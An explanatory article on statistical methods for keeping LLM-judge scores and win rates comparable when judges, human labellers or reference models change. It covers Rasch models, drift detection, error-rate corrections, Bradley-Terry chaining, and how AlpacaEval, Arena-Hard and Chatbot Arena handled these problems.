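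These shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the programme counts any equating error above half a mark as large, and equating without the rescored answers produced typical errors of 0.91 marks on form A and 0.75 on form B. The shifts also varied along the scale. The new scorers were stricter mainly with average candidates on form A, and more lenient with weak candidates on form B, by over 1.5 marks at the bottom of the scale. Correcting every score by the average shift would therefore have been wrong for many candidates.

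The programme could avoid rescoring by using only the multiple-choice questions as the anchor, since a machine marks them the same way every year. This approach still left errors of 0.73 to 0.93 marks, because the difference between the two groups on written work didn't exactly match their difference on multiple choice. An alignment evaluation could similarly use automatic checks, such as whether a target deleted a protected file. A new judge can't affect those results, but they don't reliably show changes in subtler behaviour like deception.

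Rescoring with one scorer instead of two worked nearly as well as the full procedure, but it made converted scores slightly too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. In the full procedure, an expert settled large disagreements between the two scorers, a step that cannot happen with only one scorer. A developer that averages several judge calls per transcript should likewise use the same number of calls when rescoring old transcripts.

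### A model with a term for the judge

The many-facet Rasch model extends item response theory to scores that depend on a rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Suppose higher scores mean better behaviour. Pₖ is the probability that judge j gives target n a score of k on scenario i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of a score of k − 1. The target's level of good behaviour is θₙ, the scenario's difficulty is δᵢ and the judge's severity is αⱼ. The threshold τₖ measures how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k.

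For example, suppose a target is at 1.5, the scenario's difficulty is 0.5 and the threshold for a score of 7 is 0.5. With a judge of severity 0, the log-odds are 0.5, so a 7 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 6. With a judge of severity 0.5, the two scores are equally likely.

The model can separate severity from behaviour only if the judges overlap. Suppose the old judge scored only the spring models and the new judge only the autumn models. Adding 0.5 to the level of every autumn model and 0.5 to the new judge's severity leaves every predicted score the same:

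(θ + 0.5) − (α + 0.5) = θ − α

The scores therefore fit two explanations equally well. Either the autumn models behave better and the new judge is harsher, or the models behave as before and the new judge is as harsh as the old one. More transcripts of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. But if both judges score some of the same transcripts, θ and δ are the same for both, so any consistent difference between their scores on those transcripts comes from the judges.

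*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries, most of which were written by language models. Many summaries had only one rater, but the raters overlapped on enough others to connect the data. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, which was detectable because the model used separate thresholds for each rater.

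Adjusting for the raters also changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. A model trained on human-written summaries came second on raw averages, but fell below a model trained on human feedback in an IRT analysis without rater terms. Adding the rater terms changed the ranking further. The adjusted ranking is less certain than the findings about the raters, because the researchers could not estimate a single IRT model that included system as a further term and had to fit each system separately.

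### Why one severity number may not be enough

In the many-facet Rasch model, α moves all expected scores in the same direction, so, like the conversion formulas, it can't account for judges that rank transcripts differently.

Such disagreements are common. *LLM Judges as Raters* analyzes the scores that 12 judges gave to 977 Brazilian student essays. Differences in the judges' overall severity account for 16.7% of the variance, and disagreements about particular essays account for another 14.3%. Correcting for severity would remove only the 16.7%.

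The usual accuracy statistics don't measure severity either. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A developer that checks only whether a new judge correlates with human scores as well as the old one did could miss a large shift in severity.

Researchers can add a term to the statistical model for each combination of judge and item, so that a judge's severity can differ between items. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine language models that rated social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech. Of the 90 added terms, 30 were statistically significant. Relative to their overall severity, the language models were more likely to label a comment as hate speech in general, and mostly less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence. An alignment judge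 may need separate severity estimates for deception, sabotage and misuse.

However, each added term needs its own overlapping material. A developer could make the model fit perfectly by adding a term for every transcript, but those terms would only record the new judge's scores and couldn't help convert any others.

A judge whose scores depend on trivial details of its prompt is a poor candidate for any of these corrections. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a way to check for this before comparing a judge with people. They give the judge its normal prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and fit

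P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)])

Here θⱼ is the quality of response j, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The discrimination αₚ and the thresholds βₚₖ can differ between versions, so they absorb the effects of the wording. (In this formula α does not mean severity.)

The judge passes if the spread of θ (response quality) among responses with the same score varies by less than 10% between prompts, and at least 70% of the variance in the estimates of θ reflects differences between responses rather than estimation error. Choi and colleagues then compare the judge's estimates of quality with those from human ratings. This is necessary because θ comes from the judge's own scores, so a judge that misses the same kind of lie under every prompt can still pass the consistency check.

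### Detecting an unannounced change

Trend scoring works well when a developer knows that it is replacing the judge. But a company that hosts a judge model may update it without notice, and a team that monitors a product continuously would then see only that its scores had fallen. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, gives a method for deciding whether the product or the judge has changed:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 items with human scores. These are the anchors, and neither they nor their human scores change afterwards.
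2. The judge scores a sample of the product's new outputs. A main monitor raises an alarm if scores fall too far below their normal level on any topic and criterion.
3. After every fifth new output, the current judge also rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The team records the gap between the judge's score and the human score.
4. A sequential test compares these gaps with the average gap at the start.
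5. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor, or within a set number of outputs after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed.

A worse product can't affect the scores on the anchors, so only a change in the judge should set off the anchor test. But a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which can set off the main monitor. The waiting period in step 5 gives the anchor test time to detect the change in the judge.

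The sequential test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies this by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the new gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q is the average rescaled gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier anchors. This formula represents a bet that the judge has become harsher, and a second version with the sign reversed represents a bet that it has become more lenient.

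If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bettor has no advantage. But suppose q is 0.5 and the judge becomes harsher, so that every gap is 0.45. With λ = 1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.05 with each anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 to at most 1% if the judge has not changed. There are ten such bets, one for each of two directions on each of five criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the team keeps watching. An ordinary significance test has no such limit if the team repeats it after every observation. On simulated streams in which nothing changed, repeated tests raised false alarms 75% of the time for assistant responses and 67% for summaries, compared with 3% for Li's test on both.

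Li introduced three changes to the judge, each after 300 of 1,200 outputs, and ran every condition 60 times. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23, depending on the criterion. The third artificially lowered scores by 0.25 and added noise.

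| Change to the judge | Responses: detected | Responses: median delay | Summaries: detected | Summaries: median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | 97% | 498 outputs | 83% | 555 outputs |
| Stricter prompt | 97% | 370 outputs | 100% | 205 outputs |
| Artificial drop | 97% | 120 outputs | 100% | 140 outputs |

With one anchor rescored for every five outputs, a delay of 498 outputs means about 100 rescored anchors. The test was much weaker with fewer anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 outputs, it detected the more lenient model in only 7% of runs.

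The stricter prompt was harder to attribute correctly because it could set off both alarms. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on responses and 5 of 120 on summaries. Extending the period to 300 reduced these errors to 10 and 0. The lenient model was an easier case because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores.

In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse, and Li still counted a verdict of "judge" as correct. This verdict therefore means that the team can't trust the main alarm until it has recalibrated the judge, and that the product may have become worse too.

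Li's test also pools the anchors across topics, so it may miss a change that affects only one topic. If only five of an alignment developer's 200 anchors involved sabotage, the developer would learn little about whether the judge had become more lenient about it.

For a single audit, a simpler check may be enough. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested one in which the old and new judges score the same essays and a paired t-test compares their scores. With 20 essays, four of the five version changes each had at least an 86% chance of being detected. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points on the 1,000-point scale, took about 100 essays. A developer can therefore choose the number of anchor essays based on the smallest shift that would matter.

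### Correcting scores with human labels

The developer needs some transcripts with reliable human labels to tell which judge is closer to the truth, because detecting a change doesn't show this. It can also use the labels to correct the judge's results.

Suppose the judge gives each transcript a yes-or-no verdict on misbehaviour. Let θ now be the true share of transcripts with misbehaviour. The judge flags a share q₁ of these and correctly passes a share q₀ of the clean ones. The share it flags overall is

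p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, suppose that 10% of a model's transcripts contain misbehaviour. An old judge with q₁ = 0.80 and q₀ = 0.95 flags 12.5% of them, and a new one with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90 flags 18.5%. The reported rate rises by half although the behaviour is the same. The correction gives 10% for both judges:

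old: (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.10

new: (0.185 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10

In practice, q₀ and q₁ are estimates from the labelled transcripts, so the interval has to include their uncertainty. With J for the denominator, n for the number of unlabelled transcripts, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled transcripts with and without misbehaviour, the standard error in large samples is about

(1/J) × √[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀]

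This requires that the labelled and unlabelled samples are independent and that J is not zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the same conditions for the estimator's large-sample distribution.

With the new judge, 4,000 unlabelled transcripts, 100 labelled cases of misbehaviour and 200 labelled clean transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, it would run from 8.6% to 11.4%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 labelled clean transcripts, so adding more unlabelled transcripts would hardly narrow the interval.

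Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends calculating the interval with the bootstrap instead of a formula. The developer repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the labelled and unlabelled transcripts separately, and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. When comparing two models on the same scenarios, the developer should draw both models' results for a scenario together.

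If the judge has the same error rates for two models, the difference between the models is (p_A − p_B) / J, and much of the uncertainty cancels out. Labeling transcripts from one model and using the resulting error rates for all of them relies on this assumption. Fiedler tested this approach with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions whose correct answers were known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

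| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates gave a much worse result than leaving them uncorrected, and the resulting interval clearly favored the wrong model. The shared correction also failed in mathematics, even though the two models' values of J did not differ significantly.

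PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels on the model being evaluated:

θ = Y + λ(p_all − p_labelled)

Y is the rate that people found in the labelled transcripts, and the term in brackets is the difference between the judge's rates on unlabelled and labelled transcripts. The weight λ is close to zero if the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. This method did better in both subjects, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true difference.

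A new model may misbehave in ways that are harder to notice. The judge would then catch a smaller share of its misbehaviour, and using the judge's error rates from an older model would make the new one look better than it is. People therefore need to label some transcripts from each new model. Replacing the judge takes less work, since the new judge can score transcripts that people have already labelled.

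For numerical scores, the developer can fit a function that converts the judge's scores to the human scale. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight line, fitted using Bayesian methods, with a small neural network that can learn curves. The test used GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, in place of human ratings. Morandi simulated a judge whose scores were about 0.7 points too low and also had a nonlinear distortion.

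| Correction | Labelled examples | Average error per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 |

Both the line and the network brought the overall average to within 0.08 points of the reference with only 100 examples, so the line seems good enough for published averages. With more examples, the line stopped improving while the network kept learning the curve. But the network's advantage was partly built into the test, because Morandi had given the simulated judge a distortion that no straight line could fit.

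Even a good correction can leave many errors on individual cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one severe judge failed 56% of all essays even though they passed under the human reference. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then passed 16% of all essays that should have failed.

### Human labels drift too

This may only move the problem from the judge to the people who check it. In the licensing test, trained scorers changed their standards between sittings. Morandi's method also assumes that neither the judge nor the human raters drift between collecting the labels and using them.

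If both judges score a transcript that people have already labelled, a change in the people can't explain a difference between the judges. But stored labels can become outdated. Li points out that if the meaning of a criterion changes, the judge may disagree with the old labels because it correctly applies the new meaning. For example, a developer that now counts an undisclosed shortcut as deception has to relabel its old transcripts.

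New human labels also need trend scoring. When people label transcripts from a new model, the developer can mix in some that earlier labellers have seen, without saying which. This costs more, but shifts between human labellers may be fairly small if they are well trained. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, two trained human scorers differed in average severity by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range on four sets of English essays, while the 11 LLM judges spanned 15 to 33%. A range across 11 judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people on a measure that accounts for this.

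Those scorers may not be typical of the people who label AI outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that AI developers often hire temporary workers with less training than the scorers at testing companies. Agreement among the raters in their summary data was only poor to moderate. The objection is therefore a good reason to monitor human labellers, but not to stop using them.

### Pinning the old judge or using a panel

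A developer can prevent judge drift by pinning the judge, which means keeping the same model weights, prompt and settings. This is the simplest remedy, but it works only while the judge remains available and accurate on new models' transcripts. A hosted judge carries the same risks as a hosted anchor model. During the essay study, the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 stopped serving it to the researcher between the Portuguese and English rounds. An outside evaluator that wants to pin a judge for years therefore needs an open-weight model.

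A panel averages the scores of several judges. If one of five judges becomes half a point harsher, the average moves by only 0.1. Averaging also reduces the effect of any one judge's odd scores on particular transcripts.

But when judges differ in severity, changing the panel's members can change its average score. In the essay study, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 127 below it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below. A panel of the three would average 95 points below the reference. If Llama became unavailable, the average would fall to 158 below, even though the remaining judges had not changed. The developer has to estimate each judge's severity and adjust for it, or compare only scores from panels with the same members.

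A panel doesn't remove errors that its members share. All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag it less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and reluctance to flag. If alignment judges follow a similar trend, a panel's scores could drift steadily as the developer replaces its members with more capable models.

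The panel's main advantage is that the developer can replace one judge at a time. The remaining judges then score both editions and provide the overlap that the many-facet Rasch model needs. This works best if one of them is a pinned open-weight model, because hosted judges could all change between editions. If the newer judges start to differ from the pinned one, the human-labelled transcripts can help show whether the newer judges are more accurate or merely harsher.

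## Can win rates against successive reference models be put on one scale?

Even with the same judge, win rates don't stay comparable for long, because the reference model goes out of date. Once most targets beat it on nearly every prompt, their win rates are all close to 100% and the developer has to pick a stronger reference, which lowers every target's win rate.

Rubric scores need no reference model, but small improvements are hard to detect with them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while the median improvement in the published results it collected was 0.28 points. It attributes this difficulty to scoring responses one at a time, not to the use of language-model judges. There are therefore good reasons to keep using win rates if a developer can put those from before and after a change of reference model on one scale.

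### From win rates to strengths

The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability that the judge prefers i to j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(βᵢ − βⱼ)])

Solving for the strengths gives

ln[P / (1 − P)] = βᵢ − βⱼ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win, written L(i, j) below. For a target T, an old reference R1 and a new reference R2,

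L(T, R2) = (β_T − β_R1) − (β_R2 − β_R1) = L(T, R1) − L(R2, R1)

R1's strength cancels out, so the win rates of T and R2 against R1 are enough to predict T's win rate against R2. Suppose T beats R1 on 70% of prompts and R2 beats R1 on 80%. The log-odds are 0.85 and 1.39, and their difference is −0.54, so T should beat R2 on about 37% of prompts.

Now suppose a newer target, U, beats R2 on 55% of prompts. U's log-odds against T are 0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74, so U should beat T on about 68% of prompts, even though the published win rate has fallen from 70% for T to 55% for U.

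Win rates determine only the differences between strengths. Adding the same number to every β changes no prediction, so someone has to choose the zero point. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. If R1 has 1,000 points, T has 1,147, R2 has 1,241 and U has 1,276. Giving R1 0 points instead lowers the others by 1,000 and leaves the predictions the same.

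Chaining adds linking error. With n prompts, the variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1 / [np(1 − p)]. If each comparison uses 500 independent prompts, the standard error of the predicted log-odds is

√[1/(500 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 1/(500 × 0.8 × 0.2)] = 0.148

The 95% interval for T's win rate against R2 is therefore about 30% to 44%. Comparing T and R2 directly on 500 prompts would narrow the interval to 33% to 41%. For U against T, which takes three comparisons, the interval is 60% to 75%.

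Each further reference widens the interval. If R3 replaces R2 and beats it on 80% of prompts, the margin on T's log-odds grows from 0.29 to 0.36. Two more such replacements increase it to 0.48.

These figures assume the comparisons use separate prompts. If they share prompts, an especially bad answer from R1 helps both T and R2, so some of the error cancels out. The developer can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples prompts and keeps all the comparisons on each prompt together.

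### What the formula assumes

Win rates against R1 of 70% for T and 80% for R2 are not enough to establish that T would beat R2 on 37% of prompts. Suppose a judge's preferences are always consistent and never include ties. T and R2 both beat R1 on 70% of prompts, only R2 beats it on another 10%, and neither beats it on the remaining 20%. R2 must then beat T on the 10%. The results against R1 don't show which is better on the other 90%, so T's win rate against R2 could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The Bradley-Terry model gives 37% because it assumes that one number per model explains all the results, apart from chance.

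The right formula also depends on what the judge looks for. Suppose it checks only whether each response contains a lie, prefers the honest one, and declares a tie if both or neither lie. If T lies on a share m_T of the prompts and the reference on a share m_R, T's win rate is exactly

½ + (m_R − m_T) / 2

Win rates now add up directly, without log-odds. If R1 lies on 60% of prompts, T on 20% and R2 on none, T and R2 have win rates of 70% and 80% against R1, as before, but T's win rate against R2 is 40%, not the 37% that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. This gap is small, but it grows as win rates approach 0% or 100%. If R1 lies on 90% of prompts, T and R2 have win rates of 85% and 95% against it. T's win rate against R2 is still 40%, but the formula predicts 23%.

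### A check on published scores

The log-odds conversion can be tested on scores from WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users. WildBench compares every model with three reference models, and *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists the results against each reference for 21 models. The scores run from −100 to 100, so halving them and adding 50 gives an approximate win rate. The table shows five of the models.

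| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.0% | 15.2% | 8.2 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.7% | 30.5% | 13.8 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 26.8% | 48.5% | 21.7 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 39.5% | 64.4% | 25.0 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 71.6% | 20.8 | 0.89 |

If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, the last column would be the difference in strength between the two references, so it would be the same for every model. Across all 21 models it ranges only from 0.78 to 1.02 and averages 0.90, while the difference in percentage points ranges from 8 to 25. Subtracting 0.90 from a model's log-odds against Haiku predicts its result against GPT-4 Turbo to within about three points.

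The third reference, Llama 2 70B, fits slightly less well. The difference between its results and Haiku's averages 0.36 in log-odds, but ranges from 0.22 to 0.24 for the three strongest models and reaches 0.48 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer that estimated the conversion from a single model could get another model's win rate wrong by about six percentage points. Averaging over several models reduces this risk, and choosing models similar to the new targets should reduce it further.

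These results are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions, with the same prompts and scoring method for every reference. The judge was measuring general response quality.

### How often do preferences form cycles?

A single scale can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles can arise even if each judgment is reasonable. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria:

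| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A | B | C |
| Caution | B | C | A |
| Helpfulness | C | A | B |

A beats B on honesty and helpfulness, B beats C on honesty and caution, and C beats A on caution and helpfulness.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) looked for cycles in preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order. For three closely matched models, its preferences were inconsistent on 68 prompts (8%). In many of these cases there was a near-tie: for example, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but rated A and C about equal. When the researchers did not allow for ties, so that only full cycles counted (A over B, B over C, and C over A), they found 23 (3%). For three models of clearly different quality, they found two full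 cycles.

On 67 of the 68 inconsistent prompts, swapping the order of the responses also changed the judge's preference for at least one pair. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced inconsistency by 17 to 44%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge that was much more sensitive to the order, was inconsistent on 21 to 23% of prompts.

Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist of questions reduced the 68 cases to 64. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of cases to 153. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompt changes as limited, and proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead.

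Averaging over many prompts removes most of the problem. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared all 20 of their models with one another, no three models formed a cycle in their average win rates. One cycle appeared when they used a single judgment per pair, in random order.

However, the win rates did not always fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus on 68% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus on 68%, but it won on 72%. This one difference is weak evidence against the formula, because it would be only about one and a half standard errors if the three comparisons were independent.

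Rankings were more sensitive to the reference. Each of the 20 models served as the reference in turn, and only a fifth of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. Closely matched models can swap places after very small changes, so these rank changes don't show that the scale moved much.

The researchers also fitted the Bradley-Terry model to a round robin, in which every model meets every other. With a correction for response length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes (Kendall's τ) from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that four more of the 190 model pairs matched the human order. The length correction had a much larger effect, raising the round robin's correlation from 0.684 to 0.863.

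A round robin requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows. The researchers calculate that adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 would take 19 sets of comparisons. They propose starting with a random opponent, estimating the new model's strength, and then repeatedly choosing the untried opponent closest to it. This takes five sets and gives almost the same ranking. A developer could connect a new reference to the old scale in this way, by comparing it with several earlier models of similar strength.

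### Strengths can hide disagreement

Fitting software returns a strength for every model even if the data don't fit the formula. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 60% of prompts, the best-fitting strengths are all equal. The formula then predicts 50% for every pair, and a reader who sees only the strengths can't tell that every prediction is off by ten percentage points.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found a related problem in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user queries. They asked four judges to rate responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, compared with 71% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning switched on and about 90% with it off.

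After the benchmark converted verdicts to Elo scores, the same criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Some improvement is expected because each model's score combines hundreds of verdicts, which averages out much of the noise. But the near-perfect fit could wrongly suggest that the judge had followed its rubric. Strengths chained across successive reference models have the same problem, so a developer should keep the original verdicts and check how closely they follow the stated criteria.

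### Which model makes a good reference?

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that a strong, well-known model can be the worst choice of reference model, which they call an "anchor". They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

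For each judge, the researchers first ranked the models by the full round robin. They then made 22 more rankings, each using only the comparisons with one reference model, and measured each ranking's agreement with the round robin using Kendall's τ. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ ranged from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the reference to 0.818 with OpenAI's o3. Of the 231 pairs of models, about 5 were in a different order with Gemma and 21 with o3.

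o3 was also the strongest model. The weakest models made poor references too, and the best ones came from the middle. This pattern held roughly across the judges, and o3 was always the worst reference. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, its correlation was only 0.662. In a smaller test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, correlations ranged from 0.600 for Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, to 0.964 for two mid-range ones.

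A very strong reference model gives little information because most targets lose to it. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others. Ignoring ties, if k of M models beat the reference on a prompt, that prompt distinguishes k(M − k) pairs of models. With 20 models, that is 100 of 190 pairs if ten beat the reference, but only 36 if two do.

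Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the reference. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any reference. The table shows how many prompts a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

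| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total needed at 61% informative | Total needed at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to detect the smallest difference, even with the best reference model. When a typical 54% of prompts are informative, a test that counts only wins and losses needs 1,143 prompts, while one that also uses the size of each win or loss needs about 930.

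Using several references also helps, but for DeepSeek-V3, replacing the strongest reference with a random one helped more than adding further references, raising the correlation from 0.82 to 0.92. A small trial can identify poor references in advance. With ten prompts and at least eight models, estimates of each reference's informativeness correlated above 0.91 with the results from the whole benchmark.

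Agreement with the round robin doesn't prove that a ranking is right. The round-robin rankings had correlations of only 0.33 to 0.51 with human votes, depending on the judge, and rankings based on some single reference models correlated better. The study shows only how to get nearly the same ranking from a given judge with far fewer comparisons.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to test how the choice of reference affects rankings. When they ranked models using only the votes that involved one reference, the correlation with the ranking from all the votes was between 0.40 and 0.58. The lowest correlation came from a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the official AlpacaEval reference. Each reference had only a few thousand votes, spread over many opponents, so chance explains part of the disagreement. But GPT-4 Turbo had more votes than any other model in the comparison,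 so a shortage of votes can't explain why its correlation was the lowest.

In the human votes, comparisons with a reference model usually ranked models most accurately when their ability was similar to the reference's. With a language-model judge on AlpacaEval, the researchers found no clear rule for choosing a reference. Among models within two points of each other, the average correlation with the human ranking was below 0.14 for every group of references.

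WildBench's average over three references scored 0.46 on such close pairs, while each reference alone scored 0 or below. However, averaging takes three times as many comparisons. When the researchers spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the rankings did not consistently improve.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using an average model among those under test as the reference, which means replacing it as the models improve. Keeping one reference for years makes scores easier to compare but gradually less informative. A reasonable compromise is to overlap references, adding a new one before retiring the old one.

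### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard replaced their references

AlpacaEval began in 2023 with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as its reference. Version 2.0 changed the reference to the GPT-4 Turbo preview and also changed the judge. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that the first leaderboard correlated with human votes at 0.58 and the second at 0.82, or 0.87 with a correction for length. The update made the rankings more accurate, but win rates from the two versions are not on the same scale. Chaining through the two references can't connect them, because the judge changed too.

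Arena-Hard has a similar history. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, describes the original version as 500 prompts with GPT-4-0314 as a "strong baseline model". Later models soon overtook GPT-4-0314. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* record of 72 models, o1-mini has the highest average, 0.79 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Version 2.0 has 500 new technical prompts and 250 for creative writing. Its reference is o3-mini, at least for the technical prompts. NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation software, uses o3-mini in its settings for this version, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists it at exactly 50, the expected score for the reference. o3-mini was the most informative of the 22 models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, which makes it a good choice for the models of 2025.

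Arena-Hard v2 is now ageing too. In mid-2026, LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page listed 16 models with an average score of 0.66 and a highest score of 0.86. A developer could connect a third version to the second by running both reference models on the same prompts. Connecting the second to the first would also require testing a group of models on both versions, because the second introduced new prompts.

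### How Arena-style leaderboards fix their scale

Chatbot Arena has no fixed reference, because visitors vote on changing pairs of models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announcement adopted Elo ratings, partly because the organisers wanted to update ratings as new votes and models came in. In a simple Elo system, the winner of each battle gains K(1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's chance of winning, predicted from the current ratings, and K sets the size of each update. The final scores therefore depend on the order of the battles.

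The Bradley-Terry model instead fits all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that this method converges to the models' true strengths, if such strengths exist, while the running updates do not. Arena still uses Bradley-Terry. In 2025, when it was called LMArena, it published its leaderboard code, which also adjusts for models with fewer battles.

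The leaderboard must still fix the zero point. Suppose three models score 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and the rule is that the average must be 1,000. If a new model enters at 1,300, the average rises to 1,075, so the rule lowers every score by 75, although the old models haven't changed. The early SAT scale was similar, because the programme reset it for each year's candidates. If the leaderboard instead holds one old model at 1,000, adding a new model doesn't change the other scores.

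Arena introduced "stable score anchoring" in an update to its agent leaderboard on 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Anchoring can prevent the whole scale from shifting when models are added, but it can't keep a score's meaning the same if the voters, prompts or scoring rules change.

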